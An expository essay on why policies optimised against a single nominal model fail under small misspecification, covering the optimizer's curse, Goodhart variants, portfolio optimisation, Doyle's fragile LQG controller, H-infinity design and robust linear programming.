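# Why policies optimised for one model of the world fail when the model is slightly wrong

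## What it means to optimise against a model, and how errors do harm

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation, such as a thermostat's switching rule or a central bank's formula for interest rates. Because trials in the world are slow and sometimes dangerous, people usually write down a model of the environment, which describes what follows from each action, and search for the policy that scores best in it. The single model used in that search is the nominal model. Any difference between the nominal model and the environment in which the policy later operates is model misspecification. Every model has some, and the practical question is how much a given amount of it reduces performance. A policy optimised hard against a model is often far more sensitive to the model's errors than one picked casually.

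A commuter drives to the station each morning for the 8:00 train. Her policy is a departure time and a choice of road. In her nominal model the main road takes 20 minutes, and she wants to leave as late as possible, so the best policy under that model is to leave at 7:40 exactly. If the drive really takes 21 minutes, her model is wrong by 5% and she misses every train. She could have discovered this before setting out by checking what would happen if roadworks added a minute, or three. A specific change like this, made to test a policy, is called a perturbation. If she left at 7:35, she would still catch the train after any delay of up to five minutes, so that policy has a safety margin of five minutes.

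Researchers often model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states (the time on the clock and the position of the car), actions (wait a minute, take the main road, take the back road), transition probabilities (the chance that a car on the main road at 7:40 reaches the station by 8:00) and rewards (a point for each minute in bed, minus sixty for a missed train). "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The commuter's rewards are correct, but her mistake about the length of the drive is an error in the transition probabilities.

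### A wrong model and a wrong reward

People often discuss failures of optimisation under the name of Goodhart's law. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is about the choice of what to reward. The original is narrower. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Such a pattern describes how one quantity moves with another, so it is part of somebody's model of the environment.

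The commuter's rewards or her model can be wrong. If she knows the road perfectly but her rewards leave out the danger of speeding, the policy that scores best has her driving far too fast. Her score still matches the prediction, because the rewards don't count the harm. If her rewards are right but her model is wrong, she misses the train and her score falls below the prediction. This makes model error easier to notice, at least after the event. The two faults share some of their mathematics, since in both cases a search maximises one quantity while a different one matters.

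### Selecting for favourable errors

Suppose ten options are each truly worth 0, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but she picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages about 1.5 even though the option is worth 0. The average rises to about 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

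Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and showed that it does not depend on the bell curve or on options of equal value. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option that is truly best. Then

V*ᵢ* − μ*ᵢ* ≥ V*ᵢ* − μ*ⱼ* ≥ V*ⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than *j*, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than *i*. The last term is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. So the expected disappointment, the average of the first term, cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever errors can give an inferior option the highest estimate.

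Its size depends on how far apart the options' true values are. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The 2006 paper printed much smaller disappointments (0.22 and 0.05), which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to a fault in their simulation. Ben-Haim (2019) still reproduces the old numbers in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The disappointment also depends on how the errors are correlated. If one mistaken assumption raises every estimate by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no further bias.

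When all ten options are worth 0, the analyst's false expectation leads to disappointment, but no other choice would have been better. The analyst loses value when some estimates are noisier than others, because the search then favours the noisy ones. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and in the commenter's draw they ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box marked 60 gets 45 coins when they could have had 50.

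Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, then ranks the options by posterior mean, the average true value given the estimate. With normal distributions, this pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If experience suggests that boxes hold about 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 shrinks to about 49, the exact label stays at 50, and the analyst takes the right box. But the result depends on the prior. If she had assumed a standard deviation of 10, the 60 would have shrunk only to 54 and she would still have chosen the wrong box. Ben-Haim objects more generally that the method works if one has the distributions, but that it is often unclear where they should come from. Statisticians are still refining the corrections. Mudd, Zaidi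 and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply shrinkage to online experiments, where the versions that firms select for launch tend to have inflated estimates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the objective, so a method suited to estimating the winner's value may not be the one that minimises regret.

When errors are normally distributed, searching harder mostly inflates the expectation rather than making the outcome worse. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten options has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For 1,000 options, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the gap roughly doubles, but so does the true value. Searching harder can make the outcome worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than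 under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, then among the top estimates a higher estimate goes with a lower true value.

### Optimised portfolios against equal weights

Finance gives an unusually clear measure of these effects because the alternative to optimisation is so simple. In mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then computes the weights with the best trade-off between return and variance. The naive alternative puts an equal share in each of the N assets and estimates nothing.

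*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of a study published three years later, gives an extreme example. Two assets both have a true mean return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The right weights are 50% each. If an investor estimates the first mean at 9%, the optimal weights become proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to a total of 100%, they put 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second, financing the first position by selling borrowed shares of the second. Under the nominal model this portfolio earns about 14.4% a year. In truth it earns 8%, as any mix of the two would, so the error of one percentage point raises volatility from about 20% to about 26% without raising the return.

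The published version, *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), tested 14 portfolio models on seven sets of returns. None was consistently better than equal weights on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), on a measure of the investor's utility, or on the amount of trading required. The paper also calculated that, for parameters that match the US stock market, the optimised portfolio needs around 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Several of the 14 models were Bayesian, and their shrinkage, which is designed to reduce the effect of estimation error, recovered only part of the loss. In the 2006 draft, models that forbade negative weights clearly outperformed unconstrained models that tried to allow for estimation error.

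Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the exercise on data running to 2023. They based each estimate on 120 months of data and tested the portfolios on new data. These are the monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain mean-variance portfolio, after trading costs.

| Returns | Optimised, same data for fitting and scoring | Optimised, new data | Equal weights, new data |
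|---|---|---|---|
| S&P sectors | 0.486 | 0.140 | 0.219 |
| US industries | 0.547 | 0.065 | 0.221 |
| International indexes | 0.273 | 0.044 | 0.092 |
| Market, size and value | 0.171 | 0.124 | 0.152 |
| Size and value portfolios, one factor | 0.479 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| Size and value portfolios, four factors | 0.695 | 0.422 | 0.194 |

The optimised portfolio fell short of its fitted score on all six sets. On four of them it also did worse than equal weights, though only the industry gap is statistically significant. On the last two it beat equal weights, significantly so in the four-factor case, so optimisation does sometimes help. Across all the strategies they tried, Gelmini and Uberti found more that beat equal weights than the original study had, but none that did so systematically.

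### When the error is not noise

More data reduce estimation noise but do not correct a model of the wrong form, and some of the usual safeguards fail here too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that fit a predictive model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a fitted model again to report how much the policy would improve outcomes. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers it covers, 53 worked this way.

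Bastani and colleagues used the placement of refugees in cities as their test case. An algorithm predicts each person's chance of employment in each city and assigns people to raise total expected employment. They built synthetic data closely resembling the real setting, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range claimed in published studies. Researchers often try to prevent such errors by splitting the data, choosing the policy with a model fitted to one half and scoring it with a model fitted to the other. This works if the errors are independent noise, because an estimate that is too high in one half will not tend to be too high in the other. But if both models have the same wrong form, they overrate the same placements, so scoring with the second model does not expose the first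 model's error. Real placement algorithms may still raise employment, but the simulation shows that this way of scoring them cannot establish whether they do. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a fitted model of outcomes.

### Using up slack

The second way small errors turn into large losses doesn't require many competing options or lucky noise. Suppose the payoff is *x* up to some limit and −100 beyond it, where *x* could be the load on a bridge or the commuter's minutes in bed. The nominal model puts the limit at 10, but the true limit is 9.9.

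Optimising against the nominal model gives *x* = 10, with a predicted payoff of 10 and an actual payoff of −100. A more cautious choice of 9.5 has a predicted and actual payoff of 9.5. A 1% error in one parameter has therefore put the optimised choice's payoff 110 points below its prediction, without affecting the cautious choice's payoff. Regret, the difference between a policy's payoff and that of the best policy for the true environment, is 109.9 for the optimised choice and 0.4 for the cautious one.

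The nominal model is wrong only for values of *x* between 9.9 and 10. A value picked at random between 0 and 10 would fall in that range one time in a hundred, but the optimiser always chooses *x* = 10, where the nominal payoff is highest. Staying further below the limit would protect against errors in the model, but it adds nothing to the nominal payoff, so the optimiser leaves no margin.

Even unbiased errors can do harm. If the true limit is equally likely to be 9.9 or 10.1, the nominal value of 10 is right on average, yet choosing 10 yields −100 half the time and an average payoff of −45. The harm comes from the lopsided payoff, because overshooting loses 110 points while stopping at 9.5 gives up only half a point. Choosing 10 over 9.5 therefore makes sense only if the planner puts the chance of a limit at 9.9 below about 1 in 220. Few models justify that much confidence in the last 1%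 of a parameter. The mistake is to treat the nominal limit as certain. A planner who could assign realistic probabilities to the limit would keep the margin without any special theory of robustness.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures associated with Goodhart's law into four kinds, according to how the link between a proxy (the quantity optimised) and the goal breaks down. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention itself changes the relationship. For example, a developer who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The adversarial variant involves other agents with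 their own goals, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, where the estimated value is the proxy and the true value is the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of their own environment, calls it the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both can be right, because one can predict the gap between the estimated and true values and allow for it without eliminating it.

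The slack example matches the extremal variant, more exactly the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, where proxy and goal are related in one way below a threshold and in another way above it. It fits a little loosely, because "extremal" suggests a search that has moved far from familiar conditions, while the failure in the example occurs very close to conditions where everything was fine. The refugee simulation is closer to the other extremal subtype, model insufficiency, in which a simplified model is accurate for the situations in the data but fails for those that a new policy creates. Goodhart's own monetary case is closer to the causal and adversarial variants, because people change their behaviour when the authorities change theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what he originally discussed.

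### Robust optimisation

A planner who distrusts a single model can optimise against many. Robust optimisation starts from an uncertainty set, a collection of models or parameter values that the planner wants protection against, and picks the policy whose worst result over the set is best. In symbols, with V(π, *m*) for the value of policy π in model *m* and U for the uncertainty set, the planner solves

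max over π of [ min over *m* in U of V(π, *m*) ]

This is why the rule is called maximin. It goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s built a theory of statistical decisions around minimising the largest expected loss, as if nature were an opponent choosing the worst case.

In the slack example, a planner who allows for any limit between 9.8 and 10.2 chooses 9.8 and is safe at the true value of 9.9. If the nominal limit was right, she gives up 0.2, which specialists call the price of robustness. A planner who allows only for limits between 9.95 and 10.05 chooses 9.95 and gets −100, so the method's protection depends on choosing a set that includes the true limit. Ben-Haim prefers to fix the lowest acceptable payoff, say 9, and choose the policy that can tolerate the largest error in the model and still reach it. That gives *x* = 9, which is safe for any limit down to 9,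 and the planner doesn't have to say beforehand how wrong the model might be.

Maximin also offers some protection against selecting for noise. A noisy box's label can be at most 19 coins too high, so the box marked 60 holds at least 41. The maximin choice is therefore the box with the exact label, which holds 50, and no prior is needed to make it.

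## An optimal feedback controller with no guaranteed safety margin

Control engineers took up worst-case design around 1980, after controllers that were optimal for a single model had performed poorly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall two early disappointments with a method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an optimal controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what the theory had produced. In 1978 John Doyle, a consultant at Honeywell, used an example small enough to work by hand to show how fragile LQG can be.

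### The regulator and the filter

Engineers call the system under control, such as a submarine or a furnace, the plant. Its state is a list of numbers that sums up its present condition, such as a submarine's depth, pitch and rate of climb. The controller is a policy that turns measurements into commands for the actuators, the devices that act on the plant.

The linear-quadratic regulator is the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost when the whole state is available. In a linear plant, each state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the states and the commands. The quadratic cost adds the square of the plant's deviation from its target to the square of the control effort, with weights that the designer chooses. Each optimal command is a fixed weighted sum of the states, and the designer finds the weights in this sum, called gains, by solving a matrix equation.

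Sensors usually measure only some of the states, and they add noise. The Kalman filter estimates the full state from these readings. It runs a model of the plant with the same commands the plant receives and compares the predicted sensor reading with the real one. It then shifts its estimates by a fixed multiple of the difference. The multiple is large if the designer assumes strong disturbances to the plant, because the model's predictions are then less reliable, and small if the sensor is noisy. When the disturbances and the sensor noise are Gaussian (normally distributed), no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error.

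LQG feeds the filter's estimates to the regulator as though they were the true states. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost.

### What gain and phase margins measure

A feedback signal travels from the controller through the plant and back. The loop's gain is the factor by which this trip amplifies the signal, so an actuator that pushes 10% harder than the model predicts raises the gain by 10%. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can change before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small deviations grow instead of dying out. The phase margin is the corresponding tolerance for timing errors. Engineers measure it in degrees of a cycle, so a delay of a quarter of a cycle counts as 90 degrees.

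*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the American military specifications for flight control, which require both margins to allow for errors in the mathematical model, changes caused by weather, wear and manufacturing tolerances, and calibration mistakes by maintenance crews.

The regulator has generous margins, and the reason is a short piece of geometry. For a sine wave of frequency ω, let the complex number g(ω) describe one trip round the loop, with its size giving the amplification and its angle the shift in timing. The controller subtracts the returning signal. A wave therefore sustains itself when g = −1, since it comes back at full strength and upside down, and subtracting it puts it back where it was. The distance from this critical point is |1 + g|. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman proved that an optimal regulator with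 one control satisfies

|1 + g(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

Suppose the wave comes back at its original size, so that g lies at distance 1 from zero. Since g must also lie at least 1 from the critical point, −1, the closest it can get is where 0, −1 and g form an equilateral triangle. The regulator therefore has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Now suppose the wave comes back exactly upside down, so that g is a negative number. Then g must be −2 or less, and the gain would have to fall by at least half to bring it to −1. Increasing the gain moves g further away. The regulator therefore tolerates any increase in gain and any reduction of less than half.

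In 1975, P. K. Wong extended the gain result to plants with several controls whose gains all vary at once. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans published the corresponding phase result in 1977. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that, with several controls, the guarantee holds only if the cost function penalises each control separately, without cross terms. Even so, the guarantee gave engineers reason to hope that optimal controllers were inherently robust. They did not yet know whether it still held when a Kalman filter estimated the states.

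### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two states, x₁ and x₂, one command *u* and one sensor reading *y*:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m*u* + w

*y* = x₁ + v

Without control, both states move away from zero. The command acts only on x₂, and the sensor measures only x₁. The disturbance w has intensity σ and affects both states equally, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The uncertain quantity is the actuator gain m, and the filter's model always uses its nominal value of 1.

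The cost to minimise is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + *u*², where q sets how much deviations matter compared with effort. Writing x̂₁ and x̂₂ for the filter's estimates, the optimal command is

*u* = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The filter has the same structure. It adds d(*y* − x̂₁) to the rate of change of each estimate, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ):

dx̂₁/dt = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d(*y* − x̂₁)

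dx̂₂/dt = x̂₂ + *u* + d(*y* − x̂₁)

We can find where stability ends by setting the noise to zero and looking for a value of m at which the whole system can stay at rest away from its target. At rest, all four rates of change are zero. We write e for the filter's error in the first state, x₁ − x̂₁.

1. The equation for x̂₁ gives x̂₁ + x̂₂ = −de, so the command is *u* = dfe.
2. The equation for x̂₂ then gives x̂₂ = −dfe − de, so x̂₁ = dfe and x₁ = (1 + df)e.
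3. The equation for x₁ gives x₂ = −x₁ = −(1 + df)e.
4. The equation for x₂ requires m*u* = −x₂, which means m·df·e = (1 + df)e.

Unless e is zero, the last line holds only if 1 + (1 − m)df = 0. The left-hand side is also the constant term of the system's characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. At m = 1 it equals 1 and the system is stable. If m rises until the term turns negative, the polynomial must have a positive root, and some deviation grows exponentially. Stability therefore requires

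1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or equivalently m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both f and d are 4.24, and a 5.6% rise in actuator gain destabilises the system. With q = σ = 60, both are 10 and the limit falls to 1%. At that limit, the system can rest with x₁ at 101 while the filter estimates it at 100. The resulting command of 100 is just enough to hold the system there.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the gain can also be too low. With q = σ = 1, either a fall in gain of about 8% or an extra phase lag of 9 degrees is enough to cause instability. The same regulator with both states measured is stable whenever m exceeds 2/f, which gives the last column below.

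| q and σ | f and d | Rise in gain that LQG tolerates | Fall in gain that the regulator tolerates with both states measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% | 53% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 80% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% | 98% |

Raising q penalises deviations more heavily relative to control effort, and raising σ designs the filter for larger disturbances. Doyle remarked that designers had often thought of both as informal ways to make a controller less sensitive. Raising q does help when the full state is measured, as the last column shows. In the LQG controller, however, raising q and σ shrinks the margin towards zero, and no choice of the two raises the tolerance above 6.25%.

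### Nothing in the objective rewards a margin

The controller is fragile because its filter relies on a copy of the model. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that correcting this copy whenever the plant changed, while leaving the gains alone, would restore the regulator's guarantee. They call this assumption restrictive, since a designer who knew the true m would have put it in the model from the start.

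LQG averages the cost over random noise, but always in a model where m is exactly 1. A controller that fails at m = 1.01 therefore scores as well as one that fails at m = 2, if the two perform equally at m = 1. Optimisation has again used up slack, rather than selected for lucky estimates, since the example has no noisy scores to choose between. The regulator's objective doesn't include margins either. Its guaranteed margins follow mathematically from measuring the full state, and the guarantee disappears without that assumption. If a designer gave even a small probability to m = 1.02, the expected cost with q = σ = 60 would be infinite, because deviations would grow without limit at that value of m.

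Learning a controller by trial and error does not avoid the problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies a simple search to Doyle's plant. The search starts with a randomly chosen policy and improves it step by step from its results, without using the plant's equations. It finds nearly optimal policies, but they have the same poor margins. Adding random perturbations at the plant's input during training improves the margins, because policies that fail when the input is perturbed then score badly.

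The plant is not especially hard to control. A PID controller, which is standard in industry, sets its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One common tuning recipe, applied to Doyle's plant while ignoring its instability, gives a controller that stays stable if the gain falls to a third or rises without limit. Its phase margin is 46 degrees. This is a better result than LQG achieves with a more accurate model, although the PID controller is not designed to minimise the LQG cost. However, the PID controller reacts much faster, so a given delay takes up more of each oscillation. It stays stable with an added delay of only up to 0.077 time units, compared with 0.132 for LQG with q = σ = 1.

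Some LQG controllers have better margins than the regulators they are built on, and Lehtomaki and colleagues acknowledge that Doyle's example is extreme. But they also reproduce a published LQG design with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and warn that such controllers can look quite reasonable in plots of their response over time. Those plots show the response on the nominal model, where a lack of margin has no effect. In 1978, Doyle advised checking the margins of each design separately.

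### Relaxing the filter

Doyle also suggested making the filter more robust by designing it for noise that isn't there, even though this makes it less than optimal. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) turned this into a procedure now known as loop transfer recovery. The designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input, where the commands enter, and increases it step by step. The filter then relies less on its model of what the commands do and more on the sensor. In the limit, the loop behaves as it would if the controller measured the full state.

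In Doyle's plant, this means designing the filter for a disturbance that enters x₂ alone. With q = 1 and a fictitious noise intensity of 1, the controller still tolerates a rise in gain of only about 8%. At an intensity of a million, it tolerates a sixfold rise or a fall to 52% of the nominal gain. At 10¹², it tolerates a rise of more than a hundredfold or a fall to 47%, and its phase margin is 61 degrees, practically the same as the regulator's. The improvement depends on where the noise enters. Raising σ in the original problem, where the disturbance hits both states equally, also makes the filter respond more strongly, but it destroys the margin.

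Recovery requires a minimum-phase plant, which excludes, for example, plants whose output first moves the wrong way after a command. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that it restores the margins at the plant's input or its output, but not necessarily both. They also warn against very large gains, which make the loop respond at high frequencies, where the model may give no reliable information about phase. A 60-degree phase margin does not protect the loop if the phase is completely unknown.

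### Optimising against a bounded error

Unlike loop transfer recovery, H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, includes the size of the model error in the design problem. Suppose the true plant is the nominal plant multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is an unknown stable error of size at most δ at every frequency. The designer wants one controller that keeps the feedback loop stable for every such error.

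Let T(ω) be g/(1 + g), which measures how strongly the closed loop returns a signal injected at the actuator. A signal that passes through the error Δ comes back to it multiplied by T in size. If the two factors together always shrink the signal, it dies out. This gives the small-gain condition:

δ × (the largest value of |T(ω)| over all frequencies) < 1.

The largest value is the H-infinity norm of T. Engineers in the 1960s knew that the condition was sufficient for stability. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, explains that robust control theory then established that the condition is also necessary for a suitable set of errors. If the condition fails, some error in the set makes the system unstable.

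The condition reproduces the earlier results for the counterexample. For the LQG controller with q = σ = 1, |T| peaks at zero frequency, where it equals df, or 17.9. The tolerable error is therefore 1/17.9, or 5.6%. With both states measured, the peak is f/(f − 2), or 1.89, and the tolerable error is 53%. In H-infinity design, designers make this peak part of the objective, usually with weights that allow larger errors at some frequencies than at others. H-infinity design is a form of maximin, with the bounded errors as the uncertainty set, and economists later applied it to setting interest rates.

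This protection can reduce performance. LQG averages over noise of all frequencies, while the H-infinity norm measures only the worst one, as if an adversary had chosen the disturbance. Doyle concedes that this would seem misguided for ordinary noise, and that the field compromised on performance so that it could treat noise and model error with a single measure. The set of errors can also be too large, in which case the designer gives up performance to protect against errors that will never occur. *Beyond Singular Values and Loop Shapes* (Stein, 1985) showed that tests of this kind can be arbitrarily conservative when a plant has several inputs and outputs and the requirements differ by direction.

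Many later designs combine the two objectives. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) does so for LIGO, whose detectors each use more than 300 controllers to hold their optics and other parts in place. The detectors' noise varies by 8 to 12 orders of magnitude across frequencies, which helps push the optimal solutions to the edge of stability, where small changes in the plant or small numerical errors can make the system unstable. MacMillan and McCuller therefore add an H-infinity term to the LQG cost of a mirror-alignment loop, with a setting that adjusts the stability margins. The resulting controllers look much like those that LIGO's engineers tune by hand.

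### Plants that no controller can make robust

Doyle later became sceptical of the idea of guaranteed margins. In 1996 he called it "a bit silly", and in the workshop slides *40 years of robust control* (2014) he wrote that LQG "can be gratuitously fragile" but that H-infinity methods are no panacea. The margin that is possible depends on the plant.

His slides describe a person balancing a stick on one hand while watching it. If the stick falls away from upright at an exponential rate p and the person reacts after a delay τ, the peak of |T| is at least e^(pτ) for any controller. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this bound is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and about 8.2 for a 20-centimetre stick, which falls faster. By the small-gain condition, a controller can therefore guarantee stability only against errors of at most about 39% for the long stick and 12% for the short one. No controller can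 avoid the short stick's fragility, unlike LQG's fragility on Doyle's plant, which the PID controller avoided.

Collecting more data may not be an easy remedy. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the extra cost that any algorithm incurs when learning a controller from recorded data. The limit is higher when the cost is more sensitive to errors in the model's parameters, and lower when the data carry more information about those parameters. It can be high for variants of Doyle's example and other classically fragile plants, so an algorithm may need a great deal of data to control them well. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing experiments that reveal the parameters that matter most for control, and treating the plant's design as part of the problem. In Doyle's example, an accurate second sensor for x₂ would remove the need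 for the filter and restore the regulator's guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees.

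## Linear programs whose optimal plans fail when the data change slightly

Doyle devised his plant to make a point, so it doesn't show how common such fragility is. Linear programs provide better evidence, because planners have used them for decades and researchers keep public collections of them. In a linear program, the planner chooses quantities, such as tonnes of each product, to maximise or minimise one weighted sum of them while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The weights, called coefficients, and the limits make up the nominal model. The policy is a plan that lists the chosen quantities.

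### Why the best plan has no slack

Suppose a factory can make up to 100 tonnes of a product at a profit of £10 a tonne. Each tonne releases 1 kg of a pollutant. The factory can buy filtering at £1 a unit, each unit removes 1 kg, and its permit allows a total release of 1 kg. With x tonnes of product and y units of filtering, the linear program is

maximise 10x − y, subject to x − y ≤ 1, x ≤ 100, and x and y not negative.

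On a graph of x against y, each constraint is a straight line with the permitted plans on one side, so the permitted plans fill a region with straight edges. Plans that earn equal profits also lie on a straight line. As the planner slides this line towards higher profits, the line last touches the region at a corner, or along an edge that ends in a corner. Two constraints bind at each corner, meaning they hold with nothing to spare. With n quantities, at least n constraints bind at each corner.

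A constraint with slack can still hold when its coefficients are slightly wrong, but any error in the harmful direction violates a binding one. If ten binding constraints have independent errors, each as likely to hurt as to help, the chance that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024.

The factory's best plan is x = 100 and y = 99, which earns £901 and releases exactly 1 kg. If each unit of filtering really removes 0.99 kg, the factory releases 100 − 98.01 = 1.99 kg, almost twice its limit. If each tonne of product also releases 1.01 kg, the total is 2.99 kg. These 1% errors have such a large effect because the permit limits the difference between two numbers close to 100, and 1% of either is about as large as the limit.

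### The NETLIB study

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for this kind of failure in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection. They inferred from the look of the numbers which coefficients were uncertain. A coefficient such as 8.598819 probably describes a technological process, and nobody is likely to know it to seven digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give the exact rule. They treated a coefficient as certain if it belonged to an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, and as uncertain otherwise.

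*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports a test of 90 linear programs. A commercial solver computed the optimal plan for each program, and the uncertain coefficients were then changed at random by as little as 0.01%. In 13 of the programs, the plan then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13, and in one, PILOT4, it reached 210,000%.

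PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and the published accounts print one constraint, number 372, in full. At the optimal plan, a single term with an exact coefficient contributes 104,958.3 to the constraint's weighted sum, and seven terms with uncertain coefficients subtract 104,934.9. This leaves 23.4, exactly the minimum the constraint allows. If all seven coefficients are wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 104.9, or about 450% of the limit. The 2002 paper attributes the 450% to errors of 0.01%, but errors that small could make this constraint fall short by at most 45%. The figure of 210,000% must therefore come from a different constraint.

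The plan can fail even when the errors are random rather than worst-case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew independent random errors of up to 0.1% a thousand times. Constraint 372 failed in half the draws, and in 18% of all draws it fell short by more than 150% of the limit. They also report a mean violation of 125%, which fits the other figures only as an average over the draws in which the constraint failed.

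These percentages can make the damage look worse than it is. A shortfall of 105 is about 4.5 times the limit of 23.4, but only 0.1% of the quantities that the constraint balances against each other. If somebody can buy another 105 units at the last moment, the plan still works. However, *Robust linear Optimization*, part of MOSEK's software documentation, warns that there is generally no obvious small repair and that the planner sometimes has to reshape the whole plan. In 77 of the study's programs, no violation exceeded 50%, so most of the collection was much less fragile than PILOT4.

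For the fragile programs, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed new plans that satisfied every constraint for data errors of up to 0.1% and worsened the objective by at most 1%. Far safer plans that were nearly as good had therefore been available, but, as with LQG, the nominal objective did not favour them.

### Building a robust counterpart

The robust counterpart of a linear program is a program whose constraints must hold for every choice of coefficients in the uncertainty set. For simple sets, this seemingly infinite list of constraints reduces to a short formula.

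Take one constraint, Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, and suppose that each coefficient aⱼ can lie anywhere within δⱼ of its nominal value āⱼ. If xⱼ is positive, the most harmful value is āⱼ + δⱼ. If xⱼ is negative, it is āⱼ − δⱼ. Either way the term grows by δⱼ|xⱼ|. Since each coefficient varies independently, all of them can take their most harmful values together, and the constraint holds throughout the set exactly when

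Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

Linear programming solvers cannot handle |xⱼ| directly, so the planner replaces it with a new variable yⱼ and adds the constraints −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. The result is still a linear program, though somewhat larger. A. L. Soyster published this interval version in 1973. Nemirovski (2012) recalls in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* that researchers then ignored robust optimisation until about 1997.

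If both of the factory's coefficients can be wrong by up to 1%, the permit constraint becomes 1.01x − 0.99y ≤ 1. Under the best plan, the factory still makes 100 tonnes but buys 101.01 units of filtering and earns £898.99.

The price of robustness is the value of the nominal optimum minus the value of the robust plan, both computed from the nominal coefficients. Here it is £2.01, or 0.22% of the profit, and the robust plan avoids a possible violation of 199%. The comparison overstates the nominal plan's advantage, because that plan can earn its £901 legally only if the coefficients are exactly right or wrong in its favour.

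The price of protection depends on the planner's other options. If the factory could buy at most 99 units of filtering, it would have to protect itself against the same errors by cutting production to 98.03 tonnes, and the price would rise to £19.70, or 2.2%.

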